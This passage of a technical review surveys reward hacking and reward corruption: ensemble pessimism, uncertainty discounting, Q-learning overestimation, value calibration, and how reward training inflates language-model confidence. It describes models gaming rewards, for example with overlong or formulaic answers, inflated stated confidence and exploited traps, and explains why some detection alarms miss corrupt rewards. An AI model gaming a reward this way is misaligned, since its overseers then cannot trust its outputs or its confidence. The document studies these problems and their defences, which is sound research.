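| Answer | Scores | True reward | Mean | Minimum | Variance rule | Closed form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.5, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Bad, one model wrong | 0, 0, 0, 0, 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Bad, four models wrong | 0, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 4.00 | 0 | 3.00 | 2.65 |
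| Bad, all models wrong | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

When one of the five models is wrong, the mean score ranks the bad answer above the good one, and every pessimistic rule corrects this. When four are wrong, only taking the minimum score corrects it. When all five share the error, the variance between their scores is zero and no rule applies a penalty.

The variance rule can also be too harsh. At $\beta = 1$ it gives the answer with one outlier a reward of −1, lower than any model's score, while the closed form gives 0.22. Five models are also too few to estimate variance well. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* puts the relative error for $k$ models at $\sqrt{2/(k-1)}$, which is about 71 percent for five models and would take 201 models to bring down to 10 percent. The paper adds that the variance is useful only if it tracks real epistemic uncertainty.

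The paper also derives an optimistic formula, $\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, from a standard Bayesian treatment of the same problem. Under this formula uncertainty raises the reward, and the answer with one outlier gets 2.35. So uncertainty alone doesn't give an agent a reason to be pessimistic. Designers choose pessimism because they suspect that surprisingly high rewards are errors.

### What ensembles achieved

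Coste and colleagues tested their rules on a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. A larger reward model supplied the gold score. In some runs the researchers mislabelled 25 percent of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between human raters.

In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, neither the minimum nor the variance rule led to over-optimisation. The mean rule still did when the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved final gold scores over single reward models by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning with PPO, the pessimistic rules reduced over-optimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered its final performance.

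The researchers also tracked disagreement during PPO training. With clean labels, the variance between reward models almost tripled when the language model optimised their mean. With noisy labels, it grew by a factor of about 2.5 under the mean but by only about 20 percent under the variance rule. This supports the pessimists' main assumption, since the reward models disagreed about the answers the language model learned to give. But random mislabelling doesn't favour any particular kind of answer, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when labels have a consistent bias.

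In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues looked more closely at shared errors. They pretrained the T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave them 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but when picking the best of 16 answers, two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time. RLHF increased the disagreement.

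Reward models with the same pretraining agreed with each other more than models with different pretraining did, and they tended to overrate the answers that the others scored highest. Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining therefore worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both beat single models. Neither kind eliminated reward hacking. In one example, a single reward model gave an off-topic answer a high score and the ensemble corrected it. In another, every model gave a high score to a wordy answer that did not address the request. Language models trained against the ensembles still wrote overlong summaries when the goal was summary quality, summaries that were too short when the goal was factual accuracy, and formulaic replies when the goal was helpfulness.

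Pretraining the reward models differently could not remove these errors because the models for each task still learned from the same labelled data. If raters tend to prefer longer answers, every model trained on their choices can learn that preference.

Later work has tried to reduce the computation that ensembles require. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes an uncertainty estimate intended to work with any trained reward model, without the memory and computation an ensemble needs. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives several reward models a common base network with a separate final layer for each, and takes the minimum score. Sharing the base saves computation, but it also makes the models more likely to share errors. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which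 ensembles with separately trained adapters inside the network resisted reward hacking better than those with only separate final layers.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* prefers the minimum of an ensemble's scores to the mean, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues found the minimum worse than the alternatives they tried. One explanation, proposed in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, is that the minimum ignores all but the lowest score, which works badly when an ensemble is small or its members are too alike.

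### Discounting uncertain rewards

In these experiments, the reward models stayed fixed while the language model learned. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, applies pessimism to agents that learn values from rewards as they act. The method, UARD, combines two kinds of uncertainty about an action. Model uncertainty $\sigma_m$ is the standard deviation across five value estimates. Human uncertainty $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation across ratings from three simulated annotators. If $\mu$ is the average value estimate, the agent scores each action by

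$$J = \frac{\mu}{1+\lambda(\alpha\sigma_m+\beta\sigma_h)}$$

and usually picks the action with the highest score. With the paper's settings of $\lambda = 2$ and $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$, the denominator is $1+\sigma_m+\sigma_h$. An action with an estimated value of 10 and both uncertainties at 0.5 therefore gets a score of 5.

In the main test, an agent moved around a six-by-six grid. Reaching the goal earned 10 and each step cost 0.1. A trap gave an observed reward of 4, although visiting it was bad under the true reward. Episodes ended at the goal or after 40 steps. Singha reports these averages after 500 episodes, over ten runs:

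| Agent | True return | Observed return | Trap visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −19.8 | 57.8 | 16.2 |
| Five value estimates, no discounting | −27.7 | 42.1 | 14.5 |
| UARD | −4.0 | 9.1 | 0 |

The agent with five value estimates but no discounting did no better than ordinary Q-learning on true return, so estimating uncertainty didn't help until the agent acted on it. UARD avoided the trap, but the results do not show that it learned the task. Its true return of −4.0 is exactly what an agent gets by spending all 40 steps at −0.1 without reaching the goal, but its observed return of 9.1 is what an agent would get by walking straight to the goal in the opposite corner. UARD almost never entered the trap, so the two returns should be nearly equal.

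Other figures conflict too. The paper gives the gap between observed and true return as 3.2, but by its own definition the gap is 13.1. For a ten-by-ten grid, one table lists 10 trap visits by UARD in the last 100 episodes and another lists 274. Both tables show far fewer visits by UARD than by the baselines, so the finding that UARD reduces trap visits is more credible than the reported size of the reduction.

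The simulated annotators also made the method's task much easier. One annotator's ratings had a standard deviation of 1.0 in traps and 0.2 elsewhere, so the experimenter built high human uncertainty into the corrupted states. According to the paper's appendix, all three annotators' ratings were centred on the true reward. If so, their average would have revealed the trap more directly than their disagreement did. In a separate test of the components, discounting by model uncertainty alone left 4 trap visits and discounting by human uncertainty alone left 9.

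### Caution when rewards are missing

In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) study agents that sometimes receive no reward signal, even though their actions still have good or bad effects. Their example is a robot that waters plants in a ten-by-ten room. It earns 1 for watering a dry plant and loses 1 for overwatering a plant or watering a cactus. It sees these rewards only in the left half of the room, so it learns a reward model there and uses it to predict rewards in the right half.

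This worked when both halves contained the same plants. When cacti were only in the right half, the robot watered them about as often as it watered other plants, because it had never seen the penalty. The reward model's error in the unobserved half was more than two billion times its error in the observed half.

To make the robot cautious, the researchers trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. At each update, the method samples $N$ of them and improves the policy's average score under the $k$ models that score it lowest. In the 1-of-10 version, the policy has to do well under whichever of ten sampled models gives it the lowest score. If a share $s$ of the 500 models predicts harm from some action, the chance that at least one of the ten does is $1-(1-s)^{10}$, or 65 percent when $s$ is 10 percent. A small minority of models can therefore have a large influence, but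 if none predicts harm, the chance is zero.

The final test added unfamiliar plants to the unobserved half after the robot had learned about ordinary plants and cacti in the other half. The ordinary robot watered one unfamiliar type about 4.0 times per episode, and the cautious 1-of-10 robot watered it 19 percent as often. The cautious robot also watered familiar plants 16 to 29 percent more often than the ordinary one, so it had not simply become passive. These figures measure watering, not reward, and watering less is an improvement only if the unfamiliar plants are better left dry.

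The method assumes that every reward the agent observes is truthful, and Mohammedalamen and Bowling leave untruthful rewards to future work. If a faulty sensor in the observed half returned 1 for watering a cactus, all 500 models would learn from that reading. They would probably all predict that watering cacti earns a reward, including the worst of ten.

### Whether exploited rewards look uncertain

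Singha states the assumption behind pessimism as an inequality:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\hat R(s,a) - R^*(s,a)|\,\big] \le f(\sigma_m,\sigma_h)$$

Here $\hat R$ is the observed reward, $R^*$ is the true reward and $f$ increases with both uncertainties. This would mean that large errors occur only where uncertainty is high. The answer that all five reward models overrated is a counterexample, because its error was 5 and there was no disagreement between the models.

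The assumption is most plausible when an agent first encounters a faulty reward. Suppose the house robot subtracts $1/\sqrt{n}$ from the average reward of a room it has visited $n$ times. After one visit, the shower's adjusted reward is 0, and the robot stays in the kitchen. After 100 visits, it is 0.9, the same as the kitchen's. One more visit gives the shower the higher adjusted reward, even though the sensor's error has not changed.

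Caution slows this process because the robot visits the shower only when it explores. If it visits once every 100 steps, 100 visits take about 10,000 steps. That delay could help if a person inspects the sensor in the meantime. But if the robot keeps exploring and nobody inspects the sensor, it eventually stops being cautious.

Singha found the same pattern in the gridworld. Model uncertainty tended to fall as the agent became familiar with its surroundings, while human uncertainty in the trap stayed high, at about 1.25 under noisy supervision. Singha credits human uncertainty with preventing a relapse, but by the paper's formula, human uncertainty alone may not be enough. An agent that steps in and out of the trap observes a reward of 4 every second step, for a total of about 40 at the paper's discount factor of 0.95. Human uncertainty of 1.25 reduces this to a score of about 18, which is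 still more than the goal's 10. Model uncertainty would have to stay above about 1.8 to bring the trap's score below the goal's.

RLHF with fixed reward models suits pessimism better. However often the language model produces a strange answer, that answer never enters the reward models' training data, so their disagreement about it need not fade. That may help explain why ensembles did well in the experiments by Coste and colleagues. Those experiments don't show whether the gains would last if developers regularly retrained the reward models on new human feedback. New labels could correct an exploit if raters recognised it, but if they rated it highly, retraining would make the reward models agree on the wrong score.

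Optimisation can also move a language model from errors that reward models disagree about to errors that they share. The variance rule penalises only the errors they disagree about, so further optimisation for high scores favours shared errors. Low disagreement at the end of training could therefore mean that pessimism kept the model away from bad answers, or that the model learned bad answers that the whole ensemble scores too highly, and the variance cannot distinguish between the two.

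### What caution costs

Pessimism also penalises unfamiliar good behaviour. If an excellent answer has a true reward of 3 and the five models score it 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, its minimum score is 0. The good answer in the earlier table had a minimum of 0.5, so a language model trained on the minimum would learn to prefer the good answer to the excellent one.

Singha reports that values of $\lambda$ above 10 reduced exploration and lowered final returns, while values below 2 sometimes let the agent go back to the trap. A designer who cannot observe true reward has no direct way to find the right setting. UARD also took two to three times as much computation to train as an agent with a single value estimate, and the plant-watering robot needed 500 reward models.

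Caution helps only if faults are common enough. Let $p$ be the probability that the shower's reading of 1 is false and its true reward is 0. The shower's expected reward is then $1-p$, so avoiding it is better only if $p$ is above 10 percent. At 50 percent, staying in the kitchen gains an average of 0.4 per step, and at 5 percent it loses 0.05. The robot can't work out $p$ from the shower's readings, so its designers have to supply $p$ or an assumption that implies it.

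## What a reinforcement learner's value estimates are calibrated to

Pessimism works better when an agent's uncertainty is accurate, and often it isn't. Q-learning tends to overestimate how much reward the agent will get, even when every reward is correct. Researchers have developed several ways to calibrate these predictions. Whether these methods could help an agent notice a corrupted reward depends on what they compare the predictions with.

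### Why value estimates run high

When Q-learning updates an estimate, it uses the highest value estimate among the actions available in the next state. Suppose the next state has two actions, both truly worth 5, and each estimate is equally likely to be 4 or 6.

| Estimate for action A | Estimate for action B | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |

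Each estimate is correct on average, but the higher of the two is 5.5 on average. *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning* (2022) describes this as Q-learning estimating the expected maximum (here 5.5) instead of the maximum expected value (here 5).

The bias usually grows with the number of actions. Suppose $m$ actions have the same true value, and their estimates have independent errors spread evenly between −1 and 1. The chance that every error is below $x$ is $((1+x)/2)^m$. From this, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, derive the average size of the largest error:

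$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a \epsilon_a\big] = \frac{m-1}{m+1}$$

This overestimate is 0.33 for two actions, 0.6 for four and 0.82 for ten. They also prove that overestimation doesn't require random or independent errors. If the estimates for $m$ equally good actions are right on average but have a mean squared error of $C$, the highest estimate is too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. For example, with errors of 1, 1, 1, 1 and −4, $C$ is 4 and the highest estimate is 1 too high, which is the minimum.

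Q-learning then passes the bias from one state to the next. Suppose every state has four equally good actions, and their estimates share an average bias $b$ on top of independent errors between −1 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.95, the bias settles where

$$b = 0.95\,(b + 0.6)$$

which gives 11.4. Errors of at most 1 in each estimate have produced an average error more than ten times as large, without any corruption.

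Noise in the rewards adds to the problem and takes a lot of data to overcome. For a simple problem with $k$ actions and normally distributed rewards, *ADDQ* (2025) proves that the overestimation after $n$ episodes is at least of order $\sigma\sqrt{k\log k}/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Halving this lower bound takes four times as many episodes.

Some algorithms deliberately give high values to actions they have rarely tried, to encourage exploration. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that Q-learning's overestimates are different because they appear only after updates, when the agent seems to have evidence for them.

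### The double estimator

The usual remedy is to keep two sets of estimates, learned from separate experience. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate in one set and takes that action's value from the other. In the two-action example, the second set's estimate for the chosen action is still equally likely to be 4 or 6, so it averages 5 and the bias disappears.

If the actions differ in true value, the first set will sometimes pick a worse one, and the average will fall below the value of the best action. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) describes this slight underestimation and the risk that double Q-learning gets stuck before it finds the best policy. *Self-correcting Q-Learning* (2020) proposes an estimator whose bias lies between those of Q-learning and double Q-learning.

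Van Hasselt and colleagues tested the remedy on Atari games in 2015. The standard algorithm, DQN, overestimated its returns in all 49 games. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its scores dropped as its estimates rose sharply. Using separate networks to choose and evaluate actions raised the median score from 93.5 to 114.7 percent, on a scale where random play is 0 and a human player is 100.

The inflated estimates in those two games were a useful warning of faulty learning, but the researchers measured the inflation by comparing each prediction with the discounted reward the trained agent went on to collect. Training limited every reward to between −1 and 1, so a target worth 100 points counted the same as one worth 10. A perfectly calibrated agent would therefore have predicted the limited rewards rather than the game score.

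Later methods adjust the estimates more finely. Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Balancing Value Underestimation and Overestimation with Realistic Actor-Critic*, subtract a multiple $\beta$ of an ensemble's standard deviation from its mean. The ideal $\beta$ would cancel the average error, but it differs between states and actions, and nobody knows the error in advance. Their agent therefore learns policies for a range of $\beta$ values, and the researchers keep the one that performs best in tests. Under a deceptive reward, that could be the policy that best exploits the fault.

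### Calibrating a model of the world

Some agents learn a model of what will happen next and use it to plan. Suppose an action leads either to a state worth 1 or to a state worth −1. If the model gives the good state a 60 percent chance, the expected reward is 0.2. If the real chance is 80 percent, the expected reward is 0.6, so the agent may reject a good action. Malik and colleagues correct such errors by repeating four steps:

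1. Run the agent and record which states follow its actions.
2. Train the model on part of the record.
3. On the rest, compare the model's probabilities with how often the predicted events happened, and fit a function that converts one into the other.
4. Plan with the corrected probabilities.

In one of their 2019 tests, a planner ordered perishable stock for the 100 best-selling products of a supermarket chain in Ecuador. It lost a point for every unit wasted and every unit of demand it could not meet. The last column below shows the reward recalculated with waste counted double.

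| Planner | Units wasted | Unmet demand | Reward | Reward if waste counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 3,148 | 17,358 | −20,506 | −23,654 |
| Calibrated | 7,466 | 9,327 | −16,793 | −24,259 |

Calibration reduced the loss by about 18 percent on these figures, although the paper's text gives 14 percent. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, calibration reached the best performance of the time with half as many samples as the previous leading method.

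Now suppose the shop's owners really mind waste twice as much as empty shelves. The observed reward is then corrupt, and the calibrated planner earns slightly less true reward than the uncalibrated one, even though its forecasts are better. Malik and colleagues prove that a policy has the same value under a calibrated model as in the real world, but their theorem uses the same reward function for both.

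The forecasts had a similar limitation, because the model predicted sales as a stand-in for demand. When a product sold out, demand may have exceeded recorded sales, and calibrating the model to sales would preserve that error.

### Calibrating predicted returns

Checking a predicted return directly can take a long time, because the agent has to wait for all the future rewards. Van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, propose a test that needs only single steps. They call a value estimate $v$ Bellman calibrated if, among states with the same predicted value, the next reward plus the discounted next prediction matches that value on average:

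$$\mathbb{E}\big[R + \gamma v(S') \mid v(S)\big] = v(S)$$

This is a weak requirement. Suppose two equally common states each end the episode, one with a reward of 20 and the other with a reward of 80. An agent that predicts 50 for both is calibrated but wrong by 30 each time. Van der Laan and Kallus call the error that remains after perfect calibration refinement error. If the data contain states in the same proportions as the policy visits them in the long run, they show that

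$$\text{value error} \;\le\; \frac{\text{calibration error} + \text{refinement error}}{1-\gamma}$$

One method repairs a miscalibrated value estimate by grouping states by predicted value and replacing each group's predictions with the group's average of reward plus the discounted prediction for the next state. It repeats this step with the new predictions until they settle. An alternative version can make predictions equal but cannot reverse their original order. If a boat-racing agent's estimates rank circling the lagoon above finishing the race, this version cannot rank finishing higher.

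In a test on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the repair reduced calibration error to 77 or 79 percent of its original level, depending on the measure, but reduced error in the estimated value of whole policies only to 98 percent. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports larger improvements from a related method when using logged data from one policy to estimate the value of another. Calibration reduced the average error from 2.99 to 0.71 on a standard collection of logged tasks, and from 0.176 to 0.110 on a pole-balancing task.

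Van der Laan and Kallus show that any value estimate implies a one-step reward, $v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(S')]$, and that Bellman calibration makes this implied reward match the recorded reward on average within each group. They assume that the recorded reward equals the real reward plus noise that averages to zero. A shower sensor that adds 1 to every reading violates this assumption, and calibration would build the extra 1 into the agent's predictions.

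### Calibrating uncertainty about returns

Other methods calibrate a range of possible returns. Hong, Kumar and Levine (2022), in *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train an agent on a fixed dataset to estimate lower bounds at every level of confidence. For a confidence level of $1-\delta$, the best achievable return should be above the bound with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. One version of the method subtracts a penalty from the estimate for an action that appears $n$ times in the data:

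$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and 95 percent confidence, the penalty is 0.87 for an action that appears 4 times and 0.09 for one that appears 400 times. It shrinks just as quickly when all of an action's recorded rewards are wrong. Once deployed, the agent adjusts $\delta$ to the level that best fits what it observes, so it can become less cautious if its estimates prove too low.

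In *Echoes of Socratic Doubt*, Stutts, Erricolo and colleagues (2024) train a network to predict an interval that should contain the TD target 90 percent of the time. The TD target is the observed reward plus the agent's discounted estimate of future reward. The network also estimates how much evidence it has for each prediction. On synthetic data, its uncertainty was moderate within the range it had trained on and rose sharply outside it. The method's highest scores beat those of an earlier uncertainty-based algorithm in four of five simplified Atari games. Stutts and colleagues caution that the 90 percent coverage may not hold in reinforcement learning, because an exploring agent keeps encountering data unlike the calibration data.

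A method called universal value-function uncertainties doesn't use the environment's rewards to measure uncertainty at all. Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, start with a network $g$ that has random weights and never changes. They invent a reward for which $g$ is the correct value function:

$$r_g = g(s,a) - \gamma\, g(s',a')$$

A second network learns values from this invented reward by ordinary TD learning. It can recover $g$ where the data cover what a policy would do, but not where the policy would leave the data, even several steps later. The squared difference between the two networks' outputs measures the uncertainty.

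For infinitely wide networks, Zanger and colleagues prove that the expected value of half this squared difference equals the variance of an ensemble of value networks trained on the real rewards. Their formula for that variance contains no rewards, because the rewards shift every member of the ensemble by the same amount and so cancel when the members are compared. Replacing every reward in the dataset, while keeping the same states, actions and policies, would not change how much the ensemble disagrees. Real networks are finite, so this is exact only in theory, but it shows that ensemble disagreement can be completely independent of whether the rewards are correct.

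Zanger and colleagues tested the method on agents that had to reach a door of a given colour. The training data came from an expert that consistently failed at some tasks, such as reaching doors on the north wall. Before each task, the agent could reject some of the colours. On the largest grids, agents that rejected colours at random averaged a return of 3.39, an ensemble of 35 networks averaged 6.53, and the new method averaged 6.72. Agents using the new method were therefore good at recognising tasks that their data did not cover.

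Reliable estimates of epistemic uncertainty are still hard to obtain. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) identifies practical problems in representing this uncertainty with deep networks, passing it between states and using it to choose actions.

### A perfect prediction of the wrong reward

Suppose an agent predicts a return of 90 and collects an observed return of 90, but the true return is 10. The prediction is perfect by the only standard the agent can check, and it is 80 too high by the standard its designers care about. The total error has two parts:

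$$\text{predicted} - \text{true} = (\text{predicted} - \text{observed}) + (\text{observed} - \text{true})$$

Calibrating predictions to observed returns can reduce only the first part.

| Agent | Predicted | Observed | True | Predicted − observed | Predicted − true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, correct reward | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Overestimating, correct reward | 120 | 90 | 90 | 30 | 30 |
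| Calibrated, corrupt reward | 90 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 80 |
| Overestimating, corrupt reward | 120 | 90 | 10 | 30 | 110 |
| Pessimistic, corrupt reward | 10 | 90 | 10 | −80 | 0 |

An alarm triggered when an agent expected much more reward than it observed would flag both overestimating agents, including the one whose reward is correct, but miss the calibrated agent whose reward is corrupt. Correcting overestimation in an agent with a corrupt reward would remove the only gap the alarm could detect, even though that gap had nothing to do with the corruption.

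Calibration can also remove useful caution. The pessimistic agent predicts the true return exactly, perhaps because it distrusts a reward it has seen only a few times, but it has the largest error in the table when measured against observed returns. A designer who recalibrated it to those returns would raise its prediction to 90 and make the lagoon, or the shower, look attractive to it again.

Better calibration therefore doesn't help an agent notice a reward that has always been wrong in the same way. It does help the agent recognize unfamiliar states. If the house robot's uncertainty estimates are good, they will be high before it first enters the shower. They would be just as high if the sensor worked, so they are a reason to check the reward but not evidence that it is corrupt.

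### Corruption that begins after learning

Good calibration also gives an agent a reliable baseline, which makes later changes easier to detect. Suppose one arm of a slot machine pays 1 on 60 percent of pulls and 0 otherwise, and the agent has learned this rate from correct rewards. It then checks each batch of 100 pulls against its prediction. A batch should contain 60 payouts on average, with a standard deviation of

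$$\sqrt{100 \times 0.6 \times 0.4} \approx 4.9$$

An alarm set at 75 payouts, about three standard deviations above the average, would sound by chance in 0.12 percent of batches. Suppose a fault then makes the sensor report payouts on 90 percent of pulls. The next full batch would contain about 90 payouts, six standard deviations above the average, and the alarm would almost certainly sound.

If the sensor has the same fault from the first pull, the agent learns a rate of 90 percent. Every batch then contains about 90 payouts, as predicted, and any alarm happens by chance. If somebody later repairs the sensor, payouts fall to about 60 per batch, ten standard deviations below the agent's prediction. A detector that also checked for falls would therefore raise an alarm when the reward became correct.

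Corruption that starts later is easier to notice because the agent has a record of correct rewards to compare it with. But as in Nik Khah's button game, the agent cannot tell from that record whether the machine or the sensor changed.

The baseline also has to stay fixed. If the agent keeps learning at a rate of 0.1, a sudden error of 0.3 shrinks to about 0.03 after 22 updates. A gradual fault may never produce a noticeable error. If the observed payout rate rises by 0.0001 per pull, the agent's estimate lags behind by an average of only

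$$\frac{0.0001}{0.1} = 0.001$$

The observed rate would climb from 60 to 90 percent over 3,000 pulls while the average prediction error stayed at about 0.001. Comparing new rewards with a saved copy of the original estimate would reveal the whole rise.

Recalibration can erase the evidence in the same way. In one experiment by Van der Laan and Kallus, rewards change over time. They train the value estimates on old data, then fit the correction to a small batch of current data. This is sensible if the new rewards are correct, but if they are corrupt, the correction adjusts the value estimates to match them. A designer who wants a warning should record the size of the correction before applying it.

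A reward that is corrupt from the start can still look as if it changed. In the boat race, the points system was wrong before training began, but an agent could learn to race and predict its score accurately before it discovered the lagoon. Its score per race would then suddenly exceed its prediction, as it also would if the agent had found a better racing line.

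## What reward training does to a language model's confidence

Training on rewards changes both the probabilities a language model assigns to its words and the confidence it states. It can leave the model overconfident even when the reward ranks its answers correctly, whether the reward comes from a reward model or a verifier. High confidence in a wrong answer is therefore not in itself evidence of a faulty reward.

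### Reward models that prefer high ratings

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked models to answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The models gave a wide range of ratings before preference training and mostly high ones after it.

To find out why, the researchers took pairs of answers in which one was better than the other and attached random confidence ratings, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. They then checked which answer scored higher, using the reward model ArmoRM and a Tulu 2 model trained by direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO learns from preferences without a separate reward model, but the model it trains can also score answers.

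| Comparison | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No ratings: preferred the worse answer | 8% | 25% |
| Same good answer: preferred the high rating | 97% | 60% |
| Same bad answer: preferred the high rating | 87% | 59% |
| Good answer rated low, bad answer rated high: preferred the bad answer | 59% | 36% |

A language model trained against ArmoRM can therefore raise its score by claiming more confidence, whatever the quality of its answer. This is a small case of reward corruption, because the designers did not intend to reward high stated confidence. It also makes stated confidence less reliable as a signal that an observer might use to look for other corruption.

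Leng and colleagues propose two remedies. One retrains the reward model to prefer high ratings on good answers and low ratings on bad ones. On a set of school mathematics problems, this reduced a Llama 3 model's calibration error by 6.44 percentage points compared with ordinary PPO, and raised accuracy by 2.73 points. The other remedy removes the rating, scores the answer alone and adjusts that score afterwards. If $\hat r$ is the answer's score, $\bar r$ is a running average of recent scores and $s$ is the confidence rating rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the reward is

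$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

When the average score is 1, an answer that scores 2 earns a reward of 2.8 if the model rates its confidence at 0.9 and 1.2 if it rates it at 0.1. An answer that scores 0 earns −0.8 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.8 at 0.1. This discourages confident bad answers, but the reward is linear in the confidence rating $s$, so the highest reward always comes from a rating of 0 or 1. The model therefore doesn't learn to say 70 percent when it is right 70 percent of the time.

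Both remedies also depend on existing preferences to decide which answers are good. If raters consistently favour a certain kind of wrong answer, the model will learn to be confident in it.

### Why correctness rewards favour certainty

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The most common algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to a question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that this reward doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so it doesn't train the model to be less confident when it is wrong.

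A simple example shows the difference from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. Suppose that, among yes-or-no questions that look the same to the model, the correct answer is yes 70 percent of the time. If the model says yes with probability $p$, supervised training minimises

$$-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.7$. A correctness reward has an expected value of

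$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

which is highest at $p = 1$. The rewarded model learns to say yes with complete certainty, although it is still right only 70 percent of the time.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, make a related argument about complete answers, including the reasoning:

1. For a given question, the expected reward is the total probability of all correct answers.
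2. This total reaches its maximum of 1 only when every wrong answer has a probability of zero.
3. Unless training also rewards variety, the best policy puts all its probability on a single correct answer.
4. A model's output probabilities change gradually as the question changes, so near-certainty on training questions carries over to similar questions where the same answer may be wrong.

The third step is too strong, because a model that splits its probability evenly between two correct answers also has an expected reward of 1. Training can still concentrate probability on one correct answer. In a simple policy with one adjustable score per answer, each update raises a correct answer's score in proportion to $p_i(1-J)$, where $p_i$ is the answer's probability and $J$ is the total probability of correct answers. If the only two correct answers have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, the updates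 are proportional to 0.2 and 0.05, so the more likely answer's score rises faster.

Ma and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO and saw its average confidence, based on token probabilities, rise from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Across five mathematics benchmarks, accuracy rose from 49.0 to 60.4 percent, but AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, fell from 0.796 to 0.749.

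Whether calibration also got worse depends on the measure. Ordinary calibration error fell from 0.311 to 0.248, which the paper attributes to higher accuracy. It therefore also reports positive calibration error, which counts only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. That rose from 0.312 to 0.362. But by the paper's formula, positive calibration error is part of ordinary calibration error, so it can't be larger. The reported figures must follow some other definition, which makes the fall in AUROC the clearer evidence of harm.

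### Supervised and reinforcement training compared

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), researchers at Amazon, compared these training methods in *Know When You're Wrong*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in three ways on the same data, which covered seven tasks. For classification, they measured confidence by the probability of the chosen label relative to the other labels. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities it assigned to "Yes" and "No".

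| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

According to the paper's abstract, GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but the table supports this only for DPO's AUROC. GRPO left AUROC almost unchanged and slightly reduced calibration error. Because the starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, the experiment can't show how much that earlier training harmed its confidence. It does show that supervised training can repair the model's confidence and that more GRPO does not.

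The repair made the confidence scores more useful. In one test, each model looked up extra information whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the starting model's lookups only from 25 to 31 percent of questions, because few of its scores fell between those values. For the supervised model, lookups rose from 1.6 to 83.5 percent.

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, found a similar contrast in Qwen3 models of three sizes. On a test of common sense, supervised training cut the smallest model's calibration error from 29.9 to 7.4 percent, while GRPO cut it only to 24.4 percent. GRPO also raised accuracy by 6.2 points, so the 5.5-point drop in calibration error is about what we would expect if the model's confidence stayed close to 100 percent while it answered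 more questions correctly.

The researchers traced this confidence to the model's written reasoning. They sampled 64 responses to each question before training and looked at the token that gave the final decision. For every model and dataset tested, that token had a probability above 0.99 in at least 94 percent of responses. GRPO therefore had almost no responses with lower confidence to reinforce.

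In a further test, they replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning that had led to a different label on another question. The decision changed in 92 to 100 percent of cases, and the model gave the new decision a probability close to 1. Once the reasoning was in place, the probability of the decision token measured how clearly the reasoning pointed to a decision, not whether the reasoning was sound.

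The supervised models answered immediately, while the GRPO models reasoned first, so part of the difference in calibration between the two groups may come from the reasoning rather than the rewards.

### Adding calibration to the reward

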